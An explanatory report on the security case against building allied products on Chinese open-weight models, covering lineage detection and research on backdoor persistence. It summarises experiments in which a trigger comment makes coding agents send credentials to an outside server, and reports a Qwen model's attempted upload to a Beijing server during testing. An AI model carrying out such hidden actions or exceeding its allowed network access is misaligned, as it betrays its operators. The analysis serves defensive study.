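# Security risks of building on a rival country's AI, and whether adopting an ally's AI stack reduces them

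## What is the argument about building on a rival's AI models?

On 17 March, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it billed as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and said a government programme had paid part of the training cost (Rakuten, 2026). Japanese users opened the model's configuration file the same day and found that it pointed to V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*.

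World Journal took the story from a Chinese news site, and Rakuten had not responded publicly when it appeared. Still, after the complaints, Rakuten added a file with DeepSeek's copyright notice to the download, which is hard to explain away. DeepSeek's licence allows commercial use and modification, so Rakuten was free to start from DeepSeek's work. But Rakuten (2026) did not name DeepSeek in the announcement or on the model card, the page that describes the download.

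Companies and governments in countries allied with the United States increasingly build their own products on AI models from a rival country, which in nearly all the evidence means China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, puts the number of models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, at over 100,000 on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Critics see a security risk because a model could contain hidden behaviour that its new owner can neither detect nor remove. The US government offers American AI as the safer choice.

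### The terms

A language model is a very large file of numbers, plus the software that runs it. The numbers, called weights, encode what the model has learned (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Much of the dispute arises because the developers of these models usually keep the training data private.

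Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most firms start from an existing one, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data or tasks. They may show the model examples of good answers, reward it when it succeeds at tasks (reinforcement learning), or do both. The result is called a derived model. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

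A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a model might write sound code except when a request mentions a certain company, in which case it leaves out a security check. Reading the model's file would not expose this, because the rule is spread over billions of numbers and no single line states it.

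Two other problems are often called backdoors. One is weak safeguards, which let anyone get a model's help with a cyberattack without a secret trigger. The other is ordinary malicious code, which a download can contain alongside the weights. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, warns about backdoors and calls the problem well established. He bases this on a count by the security firm Protect AI, which found over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The count shows that the platform has a problem with suspicious files, but it is very little help in estimating how many sets of weights contain a planted trigger.

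An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending network requests. The AI stack is everything an AI service depends on: chips, data centres, cloud, models, applications and the standards that connect them. The US National Security Agency divides the AI supply chain similarly, into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and treats each as a possible source of risk, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

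### Three uses that the debate runs together

"Using Chinese AI" can mean at least three things, and the danger differs a good deal between them.

Someone who types into DeepSeek's app, or whose software sends requests to DeepSeek's servers, is using a hosted service. Each request includes the question, the background material and often the earlier conversation, and can run to 100,000 words for DeepSeek V3, according to Fedasiuk. A start-up whose coding assistant uses the service therefore continually sends pieces of its private code to China, even if there is no backdoor. In 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, a German data protection authority found that the app unlawfully transferred users' data to China, and Italy's regulator blocked the processing of Italian data.

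The risks are different when a company downloads the weights and runs them on its own hardware. The Atlantic Council states flatly that open models do not send anything anywhere. That is true of the weights, which are an inert file, but less safe to say of an agent, whose tools may include a network connection. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that a downloaded Qwen model had tried to upload a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a routine security test. The test environment blocked the upload. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* also reports that outside researchers suspected the behaviour was left over from training on Alibaba's own cloud, and complained that Cohere had steered the model towards it. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one of its founders conceded that intention is hard to assign. Whatever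 the cause, a company that runs the model itself is responsible for deciding which connections the model gets.

The third use is fine-tuning the weights into a new product, as Rakuten did. As with any locally run model, the data isn't sent to the rival country. But the product has a new name and new customers, who may not know its lineage, the chain of models it descends from. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which may or may not damage a backdoor.

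Some firms refuse to use Chinese models even on their own machines. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison cites Nathan Lambert's observation that these include firms whose engineers know that model weights cannot send data back to their makers. Willison attributes their caution to the closed training data, without which nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would write backdoors into the code it produces. Their concern is therefore harmful output rather than leaked data, and running the model on their own servers does not prevent harmful output.

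Official restrictions do not always specify which uses they cover. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Cohere then asked governments to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI also apply to models that run on government computers.

### Five links

For local and fine-tuned models, the security argument has to get from "this model comes from a rival" to "use the ally's model instead". It needs five claims on the way:

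1. Someone plants hidden behaviour in the base model.
2. The behaviour survives the user's own training.
3. It escapes the tests that the user runs before deployment.
4. The trigger reaches the model in a setting where the output can do harm.
5. The recommended alternative lacks the same weakness.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Even if a behaviour was certainly planted in a model, it harms nobody if fine-tuning removes it. If the American model is just as easy to poison, a buyer who switches to it changes which country the risk comes from but little else.

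Doubts about each claim quickly add up against the argument. If, for illustration, someone gives each of the five claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the claims before it are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent.

The claims are linked, and the estimates should reflect that. A competent intelligence service would design its backdoor to survive fine-tuning and go undetected in tests, so anyone who believes in a deliberate state operation should also raise the estimates for both. Even a low result offers little reassurance for a whole country, because thousands of derived models can share one base, and if that base is compromised, they all inherit the problem at once.

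Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to give a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor. This makes the opening claim easier to believe but the closing one harder, because the evidence bears on every large model. An outsider who can slip documents into one developer's training data may be able to do the same to another's, without any involvement from Beijing or a Chinese lab.

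Researchers can plant their own backdoors to test whether they survive and whether they escape detection. The critics seem most confident that backdoors would escape detection. A model that misbehaves only on one rare input will pass a benchmark that doesn't contain that input, and Fedasiuk concludes that a security team with no clue to the trigger would find the backdoor extraordinarily difficult to detect, if it could detect it at all.

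Harm depends on where the buyer uses the model. A planted fault can do little harm in a program that drafts restaurant descriptions, but it could be serious in an agent that is allowed to write and run code for a power company. How the model is deployed is the only part of the argument that the buyer really controls. For example, Cohere's test environment stopped the Qwen upload without anyone needing to know why the model attempted it.

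The comparison with the alternative gets the least attention in public debate. If a rival could plant a hidden flaw in a model, and the flaw could survive, escape detection and cause harm, the model would be dangerous, but that wouldn't show that buying an American one is the remedy. Buying American would reduce the danger only if the American model is harder to compromise or easier to check, or if its maker is less likely to plant a flaw.

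### What Chinese law adds

Most versions of the argument base the planting claim on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Under the law, as Fedasiuk quotes it, companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". A Chinese developer that is told to help with such work is therefore legally required to comply.

For a hosted service, that duty is nearly enough to give the state access to users' data, because the data is already on the provider's servers and the state only has to ask for it. Fedasiuk goes further and describes users as depositing their documents in a database that the Chinese government can reach. The law gives the state a right to demand help, which is somewhat less than ongoing access, but a company with trade secrets would be unwise to rely on the difference.

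The law matters much less for downloaded weights. The Chinese government would have to issue its order before the release, because it cannot alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. The developer would then have to train in the behaviour without making the model worse, and publish the result where any researcher could examine it. This is possible, but the law shows only that the government could demand it, not that it has done so or that any particular model contains the behaviour. The law also can't help a buyer identify a bad model, because it applies equally to all Chinese developers. It is a reason to start with more suspicion and to run better tests.

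Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, is the usual precedent. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, points out that there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone exploiting a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. This is some evidence in Huawei's favor, given how hard Western governments have looked at the company. But it doesn't prove the equipment is safe, because intelligence services don't publish everything they find, and a kill switch meant for wartime would stay unused in peacetime.

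### Who holds what

In July 2025, the Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320. Both make it US policy to export American AI to allies as a full stack, partly so that fewer countries depend on a rival's technology. An export programme followed.

Critics make their most forceful case in the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The report draws a comparison with Huawei, whose equipment was cheap and worked, but which prompted an early warning in 2012 and, years later, a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI is worse because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, where nobody can find it as they could a radio on a mast. Rakuten fits that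 description fairly well. The foreword also raises matters unrelated to planted behaviour, such as an attacker who breached several South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That attack is alarming, but the banks' own choice of model would have made no difference to it.

Sharma draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. She argues that the power "was never in the backdoor" but in being the supplier to whom everyone must return. A country keeps the weights it has downloaded, but it still depends on the supplier for the next, better release. Events since she wrote give this argument some support. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of certain attacks, which could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models,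 and that Alibaba has unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This kind of dependence requires none of the five links and would exist even if every Chinese model were perfectly clean.

Fedasiuk wants security standards rather than a blanket ban, which he thinks nobody could enforce. Copies of DeepSeek and Qwen sit on dozens of sites, and a broad ban would also cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no link to Chinese intelligence. He would require model-sharing sites to scan files and document their origin, AI services to disclose where they process data, and models on American clouds to meet minimum safety scores. He expects the minimum scores to exclude many Chinese models. He writes that no certificate can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, and that the aim is to make casual attacks harder. This implies that the standards would protect least against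 a state that controls a model's developer, which is the main worry.

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model, Semafor reports. This is a strong answer to the fear of data flowing to China. It also covers Chinese weights that an American cloud company hosts, a case people often fail to distinguish when they talk about "Chinese AI." It does not address Willison's worry about generated code. Sacks could be right about where the data goes even if the critics are right about what the model might do.

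Defenders of open weights argue more broadly that many teams can examine an open model and repair what they find, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. An industry letter of July 2026, available from Microsoft (2026), makes this case, and its signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", a remark that Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes as a dismissal of the concerns. He is not a neutral party, because Nvidia sells the chips on which such models run. The letter's argument matters to the comparison with American AI because a buyer can examine a Chinese open-weight model but not a closed American one. How much that is worth depends on whether examination finds backdoors, which the letter's general case for openness does not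 settle.

Beijing warns its own citizens about American models in very similar terms. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports a notice from China's Ministry of State Security about weak encryption, retained data, swapped models and possible backdoors for espionage. The ministry was addressing people who reach models such as Anthropic's through unofficial resellers, so the warning was about hosted access through a middleman, not American open weights. It had a point about the resellers. In May 2026, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had documented a thriving trade in which access to Anthropic's Claude models sold for as little as a tenth of the official price. That is evidence of dishonest middlemen, but it doesn't prove that Claude has a backdoor, just as the National Intelligence Law doesn't prove that Qwen has one.

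## Which allied models are built on Chinese bases, and how can anyone tell?

Several models that a US ally or partner helped pay for, including Rakuten's, are built on Chinese weights. Most of the developers disclosed the Chinese base. Users worked out the base of Rakuten's model from technical traces, and did the same for a model from the American coding company Cursor.

### Who built on what

Rakuten did hint at a borrowed base. In its English announcement, it credited "the best from the open source community". The Japanese wording went slightly further, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026). There, Rakuten said it had developed its model from one in the open-source community, but not which one. It had been more open about an earlier, much smaller model, which it described as based on Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. A Japanese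 AI researcher complained about the change in a post quoted in King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). Rakuten trained the new model further on its own Japanese and English data, but gave no figure for how much.

One of the models that Rakuten chose to benchmark its own against also has a Chinese base. Its developer, the Japanese company Abeja, took part in the same state programme, GENIAC, which Japan's economy ministry (METI) and its research agency NEDO promote. NEDO's project summary lists three Abeja models, all with Qwen or QwQ (Alibaba's reasoning model) in their names, so Abeja did not hide their Chinese base.

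Abeja first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on more text, mostly Japanese (parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights). It then merged in part of QwQ and trained the result again, according to Featherless AI's *ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025). Abeja also made a smaller model by distillation, which meant training a smaller Qwen on the outputs of its 32-billion-parameter model, according to Featherless AI's *ABEJA-Qwen2.5-7b-Japanese-v0.1* (2025). At the start of GENIAC's next round, in remarks that METI published, Abeja's Kyo Hattori described the company's earlier work as "proprietary development", which is a generous description of models that were built on Qwen and have Qwen in their names.

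Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, though not a treaty ally. Its National Research Foundation funds AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The paper *SEA-LION* introduced third-generation models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that the programme then switched to Qwen for its flagship model.

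Alibaba supplied the base and technical help, and AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation. The base was then trained on over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Southeast Asian text, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). Alibaba had already trained the base on 36 trillion tokens, so the regional text added about 0.3 per cent.

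In May 2026, AI Singapore built a newer version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, by starting from Qwen3.6-27B and distilling from a much larger Qwen model. AI Singapore names both Qwen models on the model card.

K2 Think comes from the United Arab Emirates, another US partner. MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's state-founded AI university, and the technology group G42 released it in September 2025. The developers disclosed that they started from Qwen2.5-32B, then added supervised training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

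Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the base model. A user spotted an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that this was the base. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the base, and the rest into its own training. If so, Cursor reworked its base far more heavily than Singapore did.

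Chinese base models are a common choice in Japan, but not the only one. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, offers versions of its Namazu model based on DeepSeek, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and discloses all three bases. Other Japanese developers build on Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI*.

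### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea tried to avoid foreign bases. In 2025 its government launched a contest to build a national AI model, with a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government chose five teams from 15 candidates and required them to train their models from scratch.

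Two teams were eliminated in the first round, in January 2026. NC AI fell short on performance. Naver Cloud, part of the country's dominant internet company, scored well but had used vision encoders with weights from Qwen, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule*. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers the language model can process. The ministry also objected to an audio encoder, according to Yoo's *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*.

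Accounts of Naver's offence differ. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* says the ministry objected to Naver fine-tuning existing overseas models, which sounds as though the company had borrowed the whole model. The encoder account is more specific, and it fits Naver's defence that it had built the architecture itself and could replace the encoder with its own at any time.

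The ministry defended the rule on grounds of independence and foreign licensing risk. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called retraining from scratch "the minimum condition for independence". Engineers replied that borrowing an encoder is standard practice, and some observers asked whether an American one would have caused the same trouble. As Ryu stated it, the rule would also exclude an American encoder, but nobody has tested this. The encoder's Chinese origin intensified the dispute.

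The exclusion is not evidence that the government found a security problem. In September 2026 it chose a consortium led by the same company, Naver Cloud, to develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). It presumably would not have done so if it believed Naver had let a Chinese backdoor into its systems.

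The second round raised a different problem, because the entrant with the highest capability score was eliminated. The start-up Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first cut, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. Its three rivals, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, scored between 31 and 37, and all advanced. Motif received the lowest overall mark and filed an objection, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

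The government expects to name two finalists in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government also plans a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for more advanced models from March. Independence from foreign weights is therefore possible but expensive, and even a government committed to it seems unsure that one contest will be enough.

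### How outsiders establish lineage

The first place to look is the model card, where developers on Hugging Face can name the base model. The site uses this to draw a family tree. This works well for SEA-LION, but it depends on the developer's honesty. Rakuten left the base off its card but listed 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek V3.

The next thing to check is the configuration file, a short text file with the settings other software needs to load the weights. According to the technology blog King of Computer Media, Rakuten's file matched DeepSeek V3 in model name, number of layers (61) and layer width (7,168). The blog is openly scornful of Rakuten, but anyone can check its claim by opening the file.

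A matching configuration file by itself shows only that two models share a design. DeepSeek published its architecture, so another company could copy it and train a model from scratch, and the configuration file would look the same. A developer can also edit the file to remove the original model's name. In Rakuten's case, the DeepSeek copyright notice makes it hard to believe that the company copied only the design.

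The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, is another clue. A model's weights work only with the numbering they were trained on, so developers who build on a base usually keep its tokenizer. AI Singapore kept Qwen's, for example, according to the model card for the earlier version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. But a developer who trains a model from scratch can also adopt someone else's tokenizer to save work.

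Stronger evidence comes from the weights. Take the same block of numbers from two models, write each as a long list, *a* and *b*, and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that began separately should score near 0 on their large blocks. For two square blocks of independent random numbers as wide as DeepSeek V3's layers, the typical score is about 1/7,168, or 0.00014. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derived model still scores close to 1 against its base.

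Some small layers contain mostly positive numbers of similar size, so they can score near 1 even in unrelated models. Someone who compares only those layers could accuse an innocent developer. Many of a model's internal units can also be reordered, with matching changes elsewhere, without changing the model's behavior. A simple comparison would miss a copy reordered this way, so better tests match up the units first.

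In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a formal statistical test of whether two models started training from separate random weights. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair, including some with a good deal of further training. But 21 models is a small sample, and the models' developers weren't trying to fool the test.

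Merging muddies the picture. A Hugging Face user, TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, made a new model with this sum:

DeepSeek-R1-0528 + (RakutenAI-3.0 − DeepSeek-V3-0324)

The subtraction is meant to isolate what Rakuten's training changed, and the addition transfers that change to DeepSeek's reasoning model. A model made from several others in this way has no single base. A weight comparison would probably identify DeepSeek quickly, but Rakuten's contribution is harder to detect because it is a small adjustment spread over hundreds of billions of weights.

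None of this works when the developer keeps the weights private, as Cursor does. Outsiders then have to compare behaviour by giving the same prompts to the suspect model and to candidate bases. They check whether the suspect model agrees with one of the bases more often than unrelated models do.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested this approach on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Between 5 and 10 per cent of the derivations they reported were false alarms, and they missed 10 to 20 per cent of the real ones. This is accurate enough to start an investigation, but I would not want a procurement office to ban a supplier based on it. The largest models in the test had 4 billion parameters, while Rakuten's has 671 billion. A larger share of the alarms would also be false in a pool with fewer derived models.

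Heavy further training makes behavioural tests less reliable, because it changes how the model behaves. Distillation can also lead to errors. A model distilled from Qwen, meaning trained on its answers, may sound like Qwen without containing any of its weights, so a behavioural test could wrongly indicate that it was built on Qwen. A weight test would miss the connection between the two models. Both kinds of link could matter to a buyer worried about inherited behaviour.

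Casual impressions are much weaker evidence than any of these tests. Japanese users first became suspicious of Rakuten's model because of its answers about disputed islands and wartime history, according to World Journal. They were right that it had a Chinese base, but a model could give such answers for many reasons.

### How common are they?

Nobody knows how many products run on Chinese base models. Companies can run open-weight models on any suitable machine without telling anyone, so Stanford HAI warns that no central source has complete information. The published figures measure three different things, which commentators tend to mix up.

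Stanford HAI reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. Hugging Face has since put the Chinese share at 41 per cent. Growth probably explains some of the difference, but the two counts may also classify models differently.

Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A test server that fetches a fresh copy every night adds about 30 downloads a month and serves no customers, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it for a million customers adds one.

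The claim that Chinese models handle 30 per cent of "global workloads" comes from a much narrower dataset. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30 per cent of that traffic in some weeks, but averaged about 13 per cent over the year. The data is decent evidence about developers who choose among many models, but it does not measure global workloads, because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google and companies that run models on their own machines.

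Counts of derived models are the closest measure of how many allied models have Chinese bases. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new derived models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base, according to Stanford HAI. Like Luong's count of Qwen's descendants, this figure reflects what developers like to tinker with. Many of the models are experiments, and some are only compressed copies. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed version of Rakuten's model published by rakuten-junliu, had 47 downloads in a month.

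The counts can also miss the cases that worry critics most, because they rely largely on developers to declare which base model they used. They omit a company that leaves that field blank, however many customers it has.

### Why developers choose Chinese bases

The simplest reason to build on a Chinese model is cost. When Rakuten (2025) unveiled its model, it claimed savings of up to 90 per cent in running its own services. That is a company's claim about its own product, but there is little doubt that building on Chinese models saves money. The weights are free, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities for a lower price.

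Quality also matters. In a December 2025 ranking reproduced by Stanford HAI, 22 models from five Chinese labs scored above the best American open-weight model. The ranking relies on users' votes, which developers can game, and it is now ten months old. Still, it reflects the options AI Singapore had when it moved to Qwen a few weeks before the ranking.

Language was a large part of Qwen's appeal for Singapore. Southeast Asia has more than 1,200 languages, and many commercial models work mainly in English. Alibaba had trained the Qwen base on 119 languages and dialects, so Alibaba Cloud could offer a head start on several that the region needs. Alibaba has an interest in saying so, but AI Singapore was in a good position to judge because it had already tried Llama and Gemma.

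Licences have become more permissive. Alibaba restricted the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of the original V3, according to Stanford HAI. Later releases such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 allow almost any use. Abeja used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which were not among the restricted sizes.

The exact version can therefore matter legally. World Journal describes V3's licence as permissive, which seems to contradict Stanford HAI. Both could be right if Rakuten started from V3-0324, the later version that TylorShine used in the merge, but an anonymous user's choice of file doesn't prove that Rakuten did.

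Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that countries without leading AI labs "must build on somebody else's foundation". That is a fair description of most of them, though South Korea shows that a country willing to pay has an alternative. The others can still choose among foundations, and Sharma sees Southeast Asia's mixture of American and Chinese bases as a deliberate hedge against depending on either country. The hedge lasts only as long as switching stays easy, and she warns that switching will get harder as engineers and tools accumulate around one model family.

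### What lineage tells a buyer about safety

Users who know which base model theirs was built on can tell which security warnings to check. If researchers find a fault in Qwen3.6-27B, anyone who runs the latest SEA-LION knows to check it that day. A Rakuten customer who relied on the announcement alone would not know that a warning about DeepSeek V3 applied to them. This seems to me the best security argument for disclosure, and it holds even if no one has ever planted a backdoor.

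Knowing which base a model was built on does not replace testing it for safety. AI Singapore describes its model's ancestry in more detail than almost any other developer, but warns on the same model card that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that developers should do their own safety training. It also did not test how well the model resists users who try to manipulate it. This openness is welcome, but buyers still have to do most of the safety work themselves.

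A Chinese name in the model tree identifies the company that controlled the original training and so could have planted something harmful. It does not show that anyone did, and showing that would require evidence about the model itself.

The amount of added training may also matter. Fine-tuning on Singapore's scale leaves most of the effects of Alibaba's training in place, good or bad, while Cursor's much heavier training could have changed more. Researchers have to test directly whether either would remove a backdoor.

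## Does a backdoor survive the user's own fine-tuning?

A backdoor often survives fine-tuning, though usually in a weakened form. When researchers plant a backdoor in a model and then fine-tune it on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would, the model still tends to misbehave on some inputs that contain the trigger. The share that triggers misbehavior has ranged from none to all, depending on how the backdoor was planted and what training followed, so any single figure reflects only a particular experiment.

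A backdoor can survive further training, even though fine-tuning changes a model's weights and neural networks forget behaviour they are no longer trained on. In the best-known early test, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues applied safety training to models that wrote vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. The behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise the trigger better, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

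Hubinger's team used safety training, whereas Rakuten and AI Singapore trained their models to improve at particular languages, and Cursor trained its model to write code. Researchers have only recently tested how training for specific skills like these affects a backdoor.

### What the experiments count

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it shows the same behaviour:

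attack success rate = P(planted behaviour | trigger present)

false-trigger rate = P(planted behaviour | trigger absent)

An attacker needs a high success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero. A model that leaked passwords on every request would score 100 per cent on both, and its owner would probably soon notice. Researchers also run an ordinary benchmark to check whether the backdoored model still performs well on normal tasks.

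Researchers define one attempt in different ways, and the same model would get a different score under each. Some score a single response, some score a whole task with many steps, and some let the model try 32 times and count one misbehaviour as a success.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

A developer trains a model by running it on an example, measuring the error in its output (the loss), and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how steeply the loss changes as that weight changes. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it never counts the planted response as an error and changes the backdoor only as a side effect.

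Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the size of that side effect. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is very likely to give the planted response to the trigger. To a first approximation, one step of clean training changes it like this:

*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − *η* (*g*_backdoor · *g*_clean)

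Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the two *g*'s are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss. The dot is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of the backdoor's loss is (3, 0), and the learning rate is 0.01. If the clean task's gradient is (0, 4), the inner product is 0 and a fine-tuning step doesn't change the backdoor, because the backdoor and the clean task depend on different weights. If the clean gradient is (−1, 4), the inner product is −3, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.03 and the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If the clean gradient is (1, 4), the inner product is 3, so the backdoor's loss falls by 0.03 and the developer unknowingly strengthens the backdoor.

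Real models have billions of weights, and two unrelated lists of that many numbers are almost always nearly orthogonal, meaning their inner product is tiny compared with their size. Learning Thai grammar has little to do with whether a model uploads a password file when it sees a particular comment, so most steps of Thai training should barely affect that behaviour.

Gradients aren't random, though, since both tasks draw on many of the same skills. Zhan and colleagues measured the overlap in three backdoored models and found it negative in each, which predicts that clean training will weaken the backdoor, as it did. The backdoor with the least negative overlap survived best, but it was also the strongest at the start, so three models aren't enough to tell which factor explains its survival.

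*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the formula less well. In the smallest model tested, the gradients of a simple backdoor and of the clean task had a cosine similarity of 0.20. This positive overlap should have helped the backdoor, yet clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100 to 70 per cent. The paper took the gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text, not its weights, so the measured overlap is not quite the quantity in the formula. The formula also covers only one small step, and the gradients change during training. It explains how a backdoor can survive, but I would not trust it to predict how much is left after 3,000 steps.

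### Three coding models, before and after

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues comes closest to what a company does when it builds a coding agent on someone else's model. They planted the same backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. An odd comment in a piece of code triggered a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model as an unsuspecting developer would. They first ran 3,000 supervised updates on 5,000 records of an agent completing programming tasks, which were different from the tasks used to plant the backdoor. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on another set of tasks, with a full reward for fixing the problem and partial credit for getting close. At each stage, they gave the model 100 contexts with the trigger and the same 100 without it.

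Before the clean training, all three models responded to the trigger every time. After the supervised stage, the trigger worked 8 per cent of the time on the 3B model, 20 per cent on the 7B and 7 per cent on the 30B. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent. The supervised stage therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the backdoor still worked some of the time in the finished agent. During reinforcement learning, the backdoor never activated in the 100 clean contexts, although a true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce that result.

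With 100 trials, the margins of error are wide. If a model misbehaves on 20 of 100 inputs, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. For 7 of 100 it runs from about 3 to 14 per cent, and for 8 of 100 from about 4 to 15. The 30B model's move from 7 to 8 is one extra input and could easily be chance, but the fall from 100 to 20 is far too large to be.

These intervals account only for the choice of test inputs, not for randomness in the training run. The success rate fluctuated during the supervised stage, so a developer who stopped at a different point might have gotten a noticeably different rate.

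Zhan and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning can sometimes make a backdoor more effective. The best evidence in the same experiment is a rise from 6 to 12 per cent on the 30B model when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the session. If the two sets of 100 were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. An earlier version of the experiment provides stronger evidence, with a rise from 51 to 70 per cent on the 7B model. The choice of inputs is unlikely to explain that rise, but the result still comes from only one model.

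Reinforcement learning left the backdoors mostly intact, as one would expect. It rewarded the models for solving tasks that didn't contain the trigger, so nothing penalised the planted response. The training was also light, with 150 steps instead of 3,000 and a learning rate a hundred times smaller. By the formula, this should do little to strengthen or weaken a backdoor. A company that does reinforcement learning on an industrial scale can't conclude much from this result.

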